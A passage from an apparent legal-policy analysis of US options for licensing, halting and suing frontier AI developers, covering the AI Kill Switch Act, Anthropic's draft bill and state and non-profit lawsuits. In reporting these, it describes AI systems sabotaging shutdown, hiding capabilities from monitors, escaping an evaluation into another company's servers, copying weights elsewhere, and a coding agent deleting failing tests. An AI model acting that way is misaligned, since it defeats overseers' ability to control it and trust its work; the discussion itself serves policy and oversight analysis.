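If better training methods make AI development three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the computation, without needing a licence. About a month later, the computation required would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If efficiency only doubled each year, the capability would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, and if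 it quadrupled, about 6.3 × 10²⁴.

The agency could cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, but it would then have to license more and more small companies and university groups. It would do better to use the computation threshold to determine who must test a model for dangerous capabilities, and then use the test results to determine who needs a licence. The agency would still have to adjust the threshold, but if it set the threshold too low, a harmless developer would have to do some testing and would not lose its right to operate.

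Compute providers could help enforce the filter, because their ordinary records usually show how much computation a customer used and whether it was training a model or running one. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that invasive reporting duties could violate the Fourth and First Amendments. It recommends narrow rules that protect customers' privacy. A rule that required providers to report totals without handing over the work itself would be one example.

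Licensing does harm when it delays new models or protects established companies from competition. If a new model would raise the hypothetical developer's revenue by 10 per cent, each month of delay would cost it about $167 million. Customers would lose too, and some of them defend computer networks, which is why Transformer called the shutdown of Mythos and Fable reckless. An application that cost $50 million to prepare would take 0.25 per cent of the hypothetical developer's annual turnover, but half the money of a start-up that had raised $100 million. Large developers might come to favour a licence that kept such competitors out.

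Licensing also gives officials a way to punish critics. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. That punishment was easy to see because the president and the defence secretary announced it online, but a licensing official could punish a developer quietly by asking for one more test. The Center for American Progress cites President Trump's record of retaliation as one reason Congress should set clear rules.

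The case for requiring a licence is good when a developer wants to publish the weights of a highly capable model. It is weaker when the developer keeps the model on servers it controls, and weakest before a training run, when officials know least about what they are approving.

### Licensing the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop frontier AI rather than each model above a compute threshold. The rules would apply to a company based on a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research and development. This approach doesn't require a licence, though a company licence would be its strictest version.

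Banking law already takes a similar approach. A bank needs permission to operate, and supervisors then examine its management, finances and controls without approving every loan. An AI supervisor could likewise check whether a developer protects its weights, reports incidents honestly and gives its safety staff the power to stop a project. These safeguards matter even if the company never releases a model. Requiring a licence at the company level would also cover a developer that made many medium-sized training runs, or that gained capability by giving a trained model more computing time for each task.

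Efficiency gains would still weaken a licence triggered by a company's spending. If the cost of a capability falls threefold a year, then two years from now a company could do for $111 million what takes $1 billion today. A $1 billion trigger would still cover the largest developers, which will probably reach each new danger first, but it would miss the smaller companies that catch up. It would also miss someone who took a published model and cheaply removed its safeguards. A company licence therefore works better as a supplement to controls on publishing weights than as a replacement for them.

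Revoking a company licence would also be drastic. It would stop the hypothetical developer's whole $20 billion business because of a problem with one product, and the government ministry that relied on the product would lose it overnight. Officials tend not to use such severe penalties, so the supervisor would also need fines and orders limited to particular models.

### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

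A developer that failed to get a licence would probably argue that the government was licensing speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and the lower courts' best-known rulings come from 1990s disputes over encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish an academic paper about it along with its source code, the version that programmers read. The State Department said he needed an export licence. A federal district court ruled for Bernstein, holding that the source code was speech as much as the paper was. According to an article in Lawfare, the court even considered object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, to be a protected language. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed about source code in 1999, but the Ninth Circuit later withdrew that opinion.

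In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The Second Circuit took a similar approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld an order against a website that distributed a program for unlocking DVDs. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* notes that few other appeals courts have dealt with the question.

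Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI by separating a model's algorithms from its weights. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and weights are instructions to a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive even though its lift shafts and fire exits are not.

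They overstate *Bernstein* when they write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code. The panel expressed no opinion on it, because Snuffle's object code was not at issue. The argument that weights are unprotected because people cannot read them is also weaker than it looks. A music file is a long list of numbers that no listener could read, yet a law against distributing certain songs would plainly restrict speech. Whether the First Amendment protects weights may therefore depend on whether it protects the model's output.

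Scholars also disagree about whether AI outputs are protected speech. Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks they are not, but he surveys several who lean the other way. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton see nothing in existing law that rules out speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI, while Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute the speech to a system's programmers. Eugene Volokh emphasises the listener, since courts protect Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. The advocacy group TechFreedom, in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), calls it "wacky" to question whether strings of words are speech at all.

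Mark and Scher take a middle position. In their view, a person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is speaking through a tool and keeps their rights, but the model has no rights of its own. That seems right for the pamphlet but is less clear for an autonomous agent that sends messages its user never asked for. Many of the dangers that a licence would address come from such agents.

The abstract of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, another version of their paper, says only that the First Amendment "may provide some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs, whereas *Governing AI R&D* calls protection likely. It also emphasises the Constitution's "significant constraints" on government, and uses the term "model licensing" where the other version has "approval regulation". The main conclusion of both is that free speech does not rule out regulation. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence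 Research Institute, a non-profit worried about superintelligent AI. The institute says that Mark did most of the work, that the subject is outside its team's expertise, and that the paper is a starting point.

### Prior restraint

If models or their outputs are speech, requiring a licence is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that, to justify a ban, publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. In 1979, a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper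 published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the order.

Mark and Scher conclude that a law making AI research secret would have to pass this very strict test, and they find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger. A licensing law should therefore not cover scientific papers. Mark and Scher are more hopeful about licensing a model's release, which they call an administrative prior restraint. Courts accept such schemes if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, gives the applicant access to a court and makes the government justify a refusal.

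These safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. Films are an imperfect comparison, partly because film boards mainly looked for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Courts have not made a similar exception for technical information about weapons, so a fair procedure would not by itself make refusing a licence constitutional. A film board can also watch a film in an afternoon, whereas the FDA normally aims to review a new drug in about ten months, which few judges would consider prompt for speech.

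The result may depend on what the agency tests. Scientific American gives the example of a city that may limit the volume of all amplified music at outdoor concerts, but not of one genre only. A rule that applies regardless of what the speaker says is content-neutral and faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important government interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. A rule aimed at particular content faces strict scrutiny, which requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the government usually loses.

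A requirement to keep weights secure is content-neutral. A refusal to license a model because it explains how to cultivate a pathogen looks content-based, since the danger comes from the words it produces. A test of whether the model can break into a server by itself falls between the two, but is much closer to a regulation of conduct.

An article in Lawfare defends limits on models with hazardous capabilities. It argues that courts are likely to apply intermediate scrutiny in many cases, because such limits mainly affect tools for expression and the rights of listeners, where courts are more deferential. Another Lawfare contributor warns that a law will fail if legislators do not specify whether it regulates inputs, outputs, algorithms or weights.

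Courts have allowed a good deal of software regulation. Mark and Scher list rulings that let governments prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, require sellers of automated trading programs to register, and restrict files for making untraceable guns. Judges accepted the government's interest in what the software did, even when they were unsure whether the software was speech.

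Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to justify a content-based refusal. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching conflict resolution to groups on the government's terrorist list, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The case shows that preventing a future danger can count as a compelling interest. But the ban covered help given to designated groups, and the Court stressed that people could still advocate independently. A developer that publishes model weights is not working with a terrorist group, even if one downloads them.

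Lighter duties have a better chance in court, but they can still be challenged. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish general information about their training data, and SpaceX's AI unit sued to stop it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, a federal court found that the law probably compelled only commercial speech, which gets weaker protection, because the information helps customers choose between models. But Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state disclosure laws could violate the First Amendment, and call California an early test. Since a duty to publish a summary of training data led to a lawsuit, refusing to let a company release its main product would almost certainly lead to one too.

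### Who could issue the licences

A president who wanted a licensing scheme without a new statute would need authority from an existing one. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered the Environmental Protection Agency's use of its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to push electricity generation away from coal. The Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine.

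Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although an agency's reasoning may still persuade them.

No existing agency has clear power to license AI models in general. Mark and Scher point out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology can write AI standards but cannot enforce them, while the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI only in products such as medical devices and aircraft. They also consider the Defense Production Act a poor basis for licensing, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market. The export-control order of June 2026 concerned foreign nationals, so it gave the government no general power over releases to Americans,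 although in practice it cut off Americans' access to Fable and Mythos too.

A new statute would largely remove this objection if it named the agency, defined the covered models and expressly allowed the agency to refuse a licence. The statute would also need to give the agency a principle to guide its decisions, because Congress cannot hand over its basic lawmaking power.

The agency would still be slow. Mark and Scher describe White House review of up to 90 days before it could propose an important rule, a comment period that often lasts 60 days, and another review of up to 90 days. That makes 240 days, without counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would halve in that time. A separate law on government paperwork could add up to 208 days before the agency could send developers a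 standard form. (The steps that Mark and Scher list actually add up to 268 days, because their total seems to omit the final 60-day review.)

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these procedures. That would help it keep up, but outside scientists and small developers use the comment period to object to rules that suit the largest companies. Congress could keep full procedures for the list of harms and the grounds for refusal, and let the agency change thresholds and tests quickly and take comments afterwards. The agency would still need evidence for each change, because courts strike down rules and decisions that are arbitrary or ignore an important part of the problem.

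### Due process and takings

A developer has a right to fair procedure only if it has a legitimate claim to what it would lose. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not have to give reasons for declining to rehire a lecturer whose one-year contract had ended, because he had no such claim to another year. Mark and Scher infer that a licensing law should say exactly when a developer acquires an entitlement, and that licences should expire unless the developer renews them, because an indefinite licence would give the developer a claim with no end date.

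Taking away a current licence is harder. Georgia used to suspend the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money for possible damages. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing first on whether the driver might be at fault. A developer could likewise demand a hearing before revocation. In a 1908 case about Chicago's seizure of spoiled food, the Court decided that the government may act first in an emergency and hold the hearing later. That exception should cover a model that is helping someone attack a power grid, but not a vague worry about future models.

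Mark and Scher do not discuss takings. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a developer that had spent $1 billion on training would surely claim compensation if the agency then refused a release licence. Courts usually consider how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. A refusal would leave the developer with its model, which it could fix and submit again or perhaps use internally. If the law existed before training began, the developer would also have known the risk. A sudden ban on releasing models that developers had already trained would be more vulnerable to such a claim.

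Trade secrets raise a separate takings problem. According to an article in Lawfare, SpaceX's AI unit also challenged AB 2013 as an uncompensated taking of its secrets. The most useful precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data a pesticide maker gave the government to register its products. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property, but held that a company has no claim if it submits secrets knowing that the law allows their disclosure. It could have a claim if the government broke a promise of secrecy. An AI licensing agency could mostly avoid the issue by keeping technical evidence confidential and publishing only its decisions and reasons.

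### Which designs would survive

| Objection | Design that best survives it | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Models and outputs are speech | A licence for training runs or data centres, based on security and the use of machines | Evidence about the finished model |
| Prior restraint | A release licence that tests what a model can do, with a short deadline and the burden on government | Tests that take many months |
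| The agency lacks authority | A new statute that names the agency, the covered models and the power to refuse | Speed, because Congress must act |
| Due process | A fixed-term licence, with a hearing before revocation except in an emergency | Quick revocation in ordinary cases |
| Takings | A law in force before training begins, with confidential evidence | Control over models that developers have already trained |

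The free-speech objection is weakest before training, but that is also when the agency knows least about the model. The agency has a model to test only at release, when the objection is strongest. A company licence withstands the objection fairly well because a supervisor can examine security and management without judging anyone's words, but the harm that revocation would do to the company makes the due process problem worse.

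A reasonable compromise would copy the drug rules. A developer would notify the agency before a very large training run and could start after 30 days unless the agency found the site's security inadequate. It would need a licence only to publish the weights of a model that had shown a listed dangerous capability in testing. The hypothetical developer could train its new model after the 30 days and sell access from its own servers, subject to testing and the agency's power to stop it. If the tests showed that the model could attack a power grid by itself, the developer would need a licence to publish the weights.

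## Orders to stop: emergency powers and injunctions

If a developer has already begun something dangerous, an official or a judge may be able to order it to stop. An official authorized by statute can act within hours on the government's own information, and the company must obey the order before contesting it. A judge can act only if somebody sues, normally hears both sides, and gives reasons that a higher court can review.

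A judge can take as little as a day or two to issue a temporary restraining order, which lasts until a proper hearing. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. But a Florida judge who received a request on 28 September to restrict OpenAI's development of new models had still not ruled by mid-November.

American officials have no general power to halt an AI model. In June 2026 they used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited those controls when they announced the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

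### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The version on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so some details may have changed before they introduced it.

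The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat less than the 10²⁶ in the state laws. At half that rent, it buys 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the threshold measured in operations rises as computing gets cheaper.

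These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down altogether. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it, far longer than the 72 hours that New York allows. Covered incidents are:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
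- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition of loss of control is very broad. On a literal reading, a developer would have to report a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work, because the agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Tom's Hardware reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

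If, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary decides that an incident has occurred, the secretary can order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company carries out the order itself, and officials get no access to its servers. The company must also preserve the model's weights, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in effect in the meantime, and the request counts as denied if the secretary doesn't respond within five days. The company has 60 days to seek review in the D.C. Circuit.

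The penalty is up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher figure is about 36 per cent of the hypothetical developer's daily revenue of about $55 million. That should be enough to make the developer obey an order covering a minor product. But if the order covers a model that brings in more than $20 million a day, the developer would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in penalties. The penalty would be a smaller burden on larger companies. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, and $20 million is 16 per cent of that. If a company still refused to obey, the secretary could ask the attorney general to sue, and a judge could punish further defiance as contempt, so enforcing even an official's order would ultimately depend on a court.

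A clause near the end of the bill weakens the penalties by excusing violations caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency could argue that it had 30 days to repair the mechanism, during which the penalties might otherwise have reached $600 million.

### Would the Act have covered the breach that prompted it?

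Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill may not cover such a breach. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this breach began in an internal OpenAI evaluation. Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model.

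The scope of the testing exclusion is arguable. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, as testing in a controlled environment. An agent that has reached another company's servers has left that environment, so the exclusion arguably stops applying when the agent escapes. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its evaluation was still running at the time. Officials would have to settle the question during an emergency.

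Accounts of the model also differ. Asianet Newsable reported that the sponsors blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI appears to have given GPT-5.6 to a few companies in June. But a model that first reached customers in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so on a literal reading it fails the $500 million test. Every new model would fail that test in the year of its release, when officials know least about it. The government could reply that the test counts the combined revenue of all a company's covered systems. That reading makes more sense but fits the wording less well.

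The secretary could fix part of this. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system by rule within 90 days and every year afterwards, and those updates could extend the bill to new and unreleased models. The bill gives the secretary no similar power over the definition of an incident, and only Congress could remove the testing exclusion.

An emergency order also cannot be issued until an incident has occurred, so even strong evidence that a model would help someone attack a power grid next week would not be enough. The bill's list of possible orders does not mention stopping a training run. The list is not exhaustive, and "shut down" might cover a run, but a developer would have a decent argument that the bill does not cover unfinished models at all.

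Some critics think the power would be useless or harmful even with better definitions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the power immediately against an intrusion. He also expected companies to treat the government's standard as all the safety they needed. His first objection is partly right, because a company can switch off only the copies it controls, and a model that had copied its weights elsewhere would keep running. His second is weaker, since there is no binding federal standard now and the bill would not stop a company from doing more.

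Political misuse is a more serious danger. The definition of loss of control is so broad that a secretary who wanted to punish a developer could find a pretext in almost any log of agents' mistakes. The company could go to court, but the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the defence secretary in September when it upheld Anthropic's designation.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

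### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a judge decide whether to block an AI model's release or use. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could seek such an order, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

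Because a risk would be enough, this draft would let the government act earlier than the Kill Switch Act would, but only against much worse harms. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The department could still argue that an agent that broke into one company might break into a hospital network next. It would have to prove this largely from evidence the developer holds, though outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

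Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design. Officials cut off its best models in June without a hearing, and the draft would apparently have required them to persuade a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval is good protection against a vindictive official, but a dangerous model could keep running until the judge ruled. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting an official halt a model for, say, ten days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

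### What a plaintiff must prove

Without a new statute, anyone who wants to stop a developer has to ask a court for an injunction under existing law. A federal judge in Orlando called this "an extraordinary remedy" in U.S. District Court's *Bell v. Orange County, Florida* (2025), an unrelated case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction from a federal court must show that:

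1. it will probably win the case
2. without the order it will probably suffer irreparable harm, which money cannot put right
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order
4. the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off California to protect whales. The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm as enough for an injunction, but the Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely. This is a serious obstacle for someone who fears a catastrophe with a 2 per cent probability, however many people it would kill. California's courts are more flexible. They weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm to each side, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

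Companies face the same test when they sue. In August 2026 SpaceX's AI unit asked a federal court to block Minnesota's law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. The court had already refused a temporary restraining order. In *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the state argued that the company could show neither irreparable harm nor likely success.

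Another obstacle is that California normally requires a private plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction to put up security for the defendant's losses, in case the order turns out to be a mistake. If a new model would raise the hypothetical developer's revenue by 10 per cent, a six-month delay would cost it about $1 billion, and few charities could put up even a small part of that.

Several plaintiffs have nevertheless asked courts to restrict AI development or deployment:

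| Plaintiff | Court and date | Main allegation | Restriction requested | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer in Hawaii | Federal court, 2025 | Defective products and public nuisance | No deployment in Hawaii until OpenAI adopts safety measures | OpenAI was seeking dismissal in August 2025 |
| Florida | State court, June 2026; motion in September | Deceptive marketing, negligence and public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without outside safeguards and approval | Motion pending in mid-November 2026 |
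| Eight states | Courts across the country, October 2026 | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | No self-improving OpenAI models without assured alignment | No ruling reported in mid-November 2026 |
| Four non-profits | California state court, 12 November 2026 | Unfair business practices | No systems beyond each company's current best | Newly filed in mid-November 2026 |

### The suit to freeze five developers

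Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law suits their case because a judge can apply it to a company that has only proposed to engage in such a practice. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the law, but these plaintiffs mainly want a court order.

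The plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating California's policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The companies will probably point to SB 53, in which the legislature considered catastrophic risk, chose to require publication and reporting rather than impose a ban, and left the penalties to the attorney general. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what another law clearly permits. SB 53 regulates the training of dangerous models without clearly permitting it, so this defence probably would not end the case. But it would make a judge reluctant to go much further than the legislature had.

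The plaintiffs also need standing. Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters then limited private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so fear of extinction does not qualify. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

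That can be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association said its staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The state's Supreme Court held that an organisation has standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit. But the four groups must also connect their spending to the conduct they want to stop. Heat Initiative spent time on the harm existing chatbots do to children, and the development of the next model did not obviously cause it to spend that time. The plaintiffs would probably do worse in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that groups opposed to an abortion drug could not gain standing by spending money to oppose how the FDA regulated it.

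### Public nuisance before the harm

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. Blocked roads and polluted rivers are classic examples. Plaintiffs have had mixed results extending the idea to products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta in August 2026, in addition to a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

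Those cases concerned harm that the states said had already happened. The non-profits cite past incidents too, but they want an order against future models. Courts can sometimes stop a nuisance before it does damage. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous-waste landfill above an old coal mine and remove the waste, because the evidence showed that serious harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan, who agreed with the result, thought a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe.

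The non-profits have a real argument on Ryan's view, because a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and courts prevent much smaller harms. The majority's approach is harder for them, because much of their evidence of future catastrophe comes from executives' statements. The non-profits quote Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", but that estimate covers the whole technology over no fixed period, and a judge would need to know how much danger Anthropic's next model adds. The documented intrusions are better evidence because they show that developers have already lost control of agents, but they do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

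The order would be hard to apply. The plaintiffs want to ban each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its most capable current model. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that existing products could stay on sale. Whether one model is more capable than another can be unclear, because a new model may be better than its predecessor at chemistry and worse at coding, and an old model becomes more capable when engineers give it better tools. A judge can punish contempt only if the order made clear what it prohibited. If "current" includes unreleased models, the company with the most advanced secret model would get the loosest limit. Companies that are behind could not catch up, while developers outside the lawsuit could carry on.

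### Florida and the eight states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, and a federal judge had sent it back to state court by mid-September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Deciding which court should hear the case took more than two months.

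On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), his requests include a ban on developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval. He also wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop misrepresenting its safety.

Florida has some advantages over the non-profits. It does not need to show that it lost money, and it argues that its consumer-protection statute requires only a "clear legal right" to an order, which it can establish by showing that it will probably win. Legislatures often make injunctions easier for the state to get than for private plaintiffs. Florida also has more specific evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, Uthmeier quotes Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who saw "a meaningful risk" of an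 irreversible loss of control in the very near term and thought OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Uthmeier also argues that the defendants have publicly endorsed the order he wants. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," he wrote, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. OpenAI replied that policy should cover the whole industry, not just one company. That is reasonable, because a company can want everyone to slow down without wanting to stop alone, but it is less convincing given Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control.

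Three days before the motion, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models. A voluntary pause does not normally defeat a request for an injunction, because the company could resume training, but it makes the request less urgent.

The weakest part of Florida's case is the connection between the alleged wrong and the remedy. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop misleading them and perhaps to keep children off the service. That wrong would not by itself justify requiring OpenAI to get approval before it trains an unrelated model. The statute also provides for an injunction "effective throughout the state", which would have little effect on a data centre elsewhere. Florida's negligence and nuisance claims fit the broader order better, but they raise the same problem of proving future harm.

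The eight states' suits have a similar mismatch. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. No accepted test for alignment exists, so a judge who granted the order would either have to invent one or, in effect, ban the work outright.

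### Hawaii and the political-question defence

The Hawaii plaintiff asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had endorsed. Those measures included a promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, according to the plaintiff's own account, republished by Today Headline. A court can supervise an order to keep a specific promise more easily than an order to make AI safe, but a public promise does not always create a legal duty.

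OpenAI invoked the political question doctrine, under which federal courts refuse to decide certain matters that belong to Congress or the president. It said the claims raised "general policy grievances", according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

The doctrine is narrower than that. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed situations where it applies, including when the Constitution assigns a question to another branch of government or when judges have no workable standard for answering it. A claim that a product is defective does not become a political question just because politicians also argue about the product. OpenAI's defence is stronger when a plaintiff asks a judge to decide how much catastrophic risk the country should accept. State courts do not have to follow the federal doctrine, but their judges may share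 the concern behind it.

### Should judges stop AI development?

The Hawaii plaintiff sued after spending two years on state AI bills that died early. His experience illustrates the main argument for going to court, which is that a judge must rule on a properly brought claim, whereas a legislature can ignore a problem indefinitely. Courts applied existing negligence and nuisance law to cars and chemical plants without waiting for new statutes. Matthew Platkin, the plaintiffs' lawyer in San Francisco and a former attorney general of New Jersey, wants the court to intervene before the harm becomes irreversible, according to Orlando Advocate. Litigation can also force a company to hand over internal safety tests and make its executives answer questions under oath, so even an unsuccessful suit may reveal something useful.

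Judges have less technical expertise than a specialist agency. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked a federal court to cap power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had given the question to the Environmental Protection Agency, which was better equipped to decide it. No agency has comparable authority over frontier AI, so the case is a weaker precedent here. Judges can appoint their own experts, as they do in patent and medical cases, but experts disagree sharply about how dangerous the next models will be.

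The objection that judges lack a mandate to order a freeze is stronger. A freeze would delay medical research and cyber defences as well as dangerous models, and it might help foreign competitors. Elected legislators should weigh those drawbacks. They can also apply one rule to every company, while a judge can bind only the parties to the case. A legislature that has not ordered a freeze may still have considered the risk, as California did when it passed SB 53.

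Judges can supervise complicated work. Judge Harold Greene spent more than a decade overseeing the settlement that broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly, and courts have appointed monitors to reform prisons and police departments. But phone companies and prisons change slowly. A monitor of AI research would have to judge new training methods every few weeks, and the company could challenge each decision in court.

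A judge could avoid most of these difficulties by ordering something narrower than a freeze. If the plaintiffs prove that a developer's agents broke into other people's computers, the judge could forbid the developer to test such agents on any system that can reach the internet until an independent expert has checked how the agents are isolated. That order would address a harm that has already happened, and an engineer could tell whether the developer was obeying it.

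## Liability after harm

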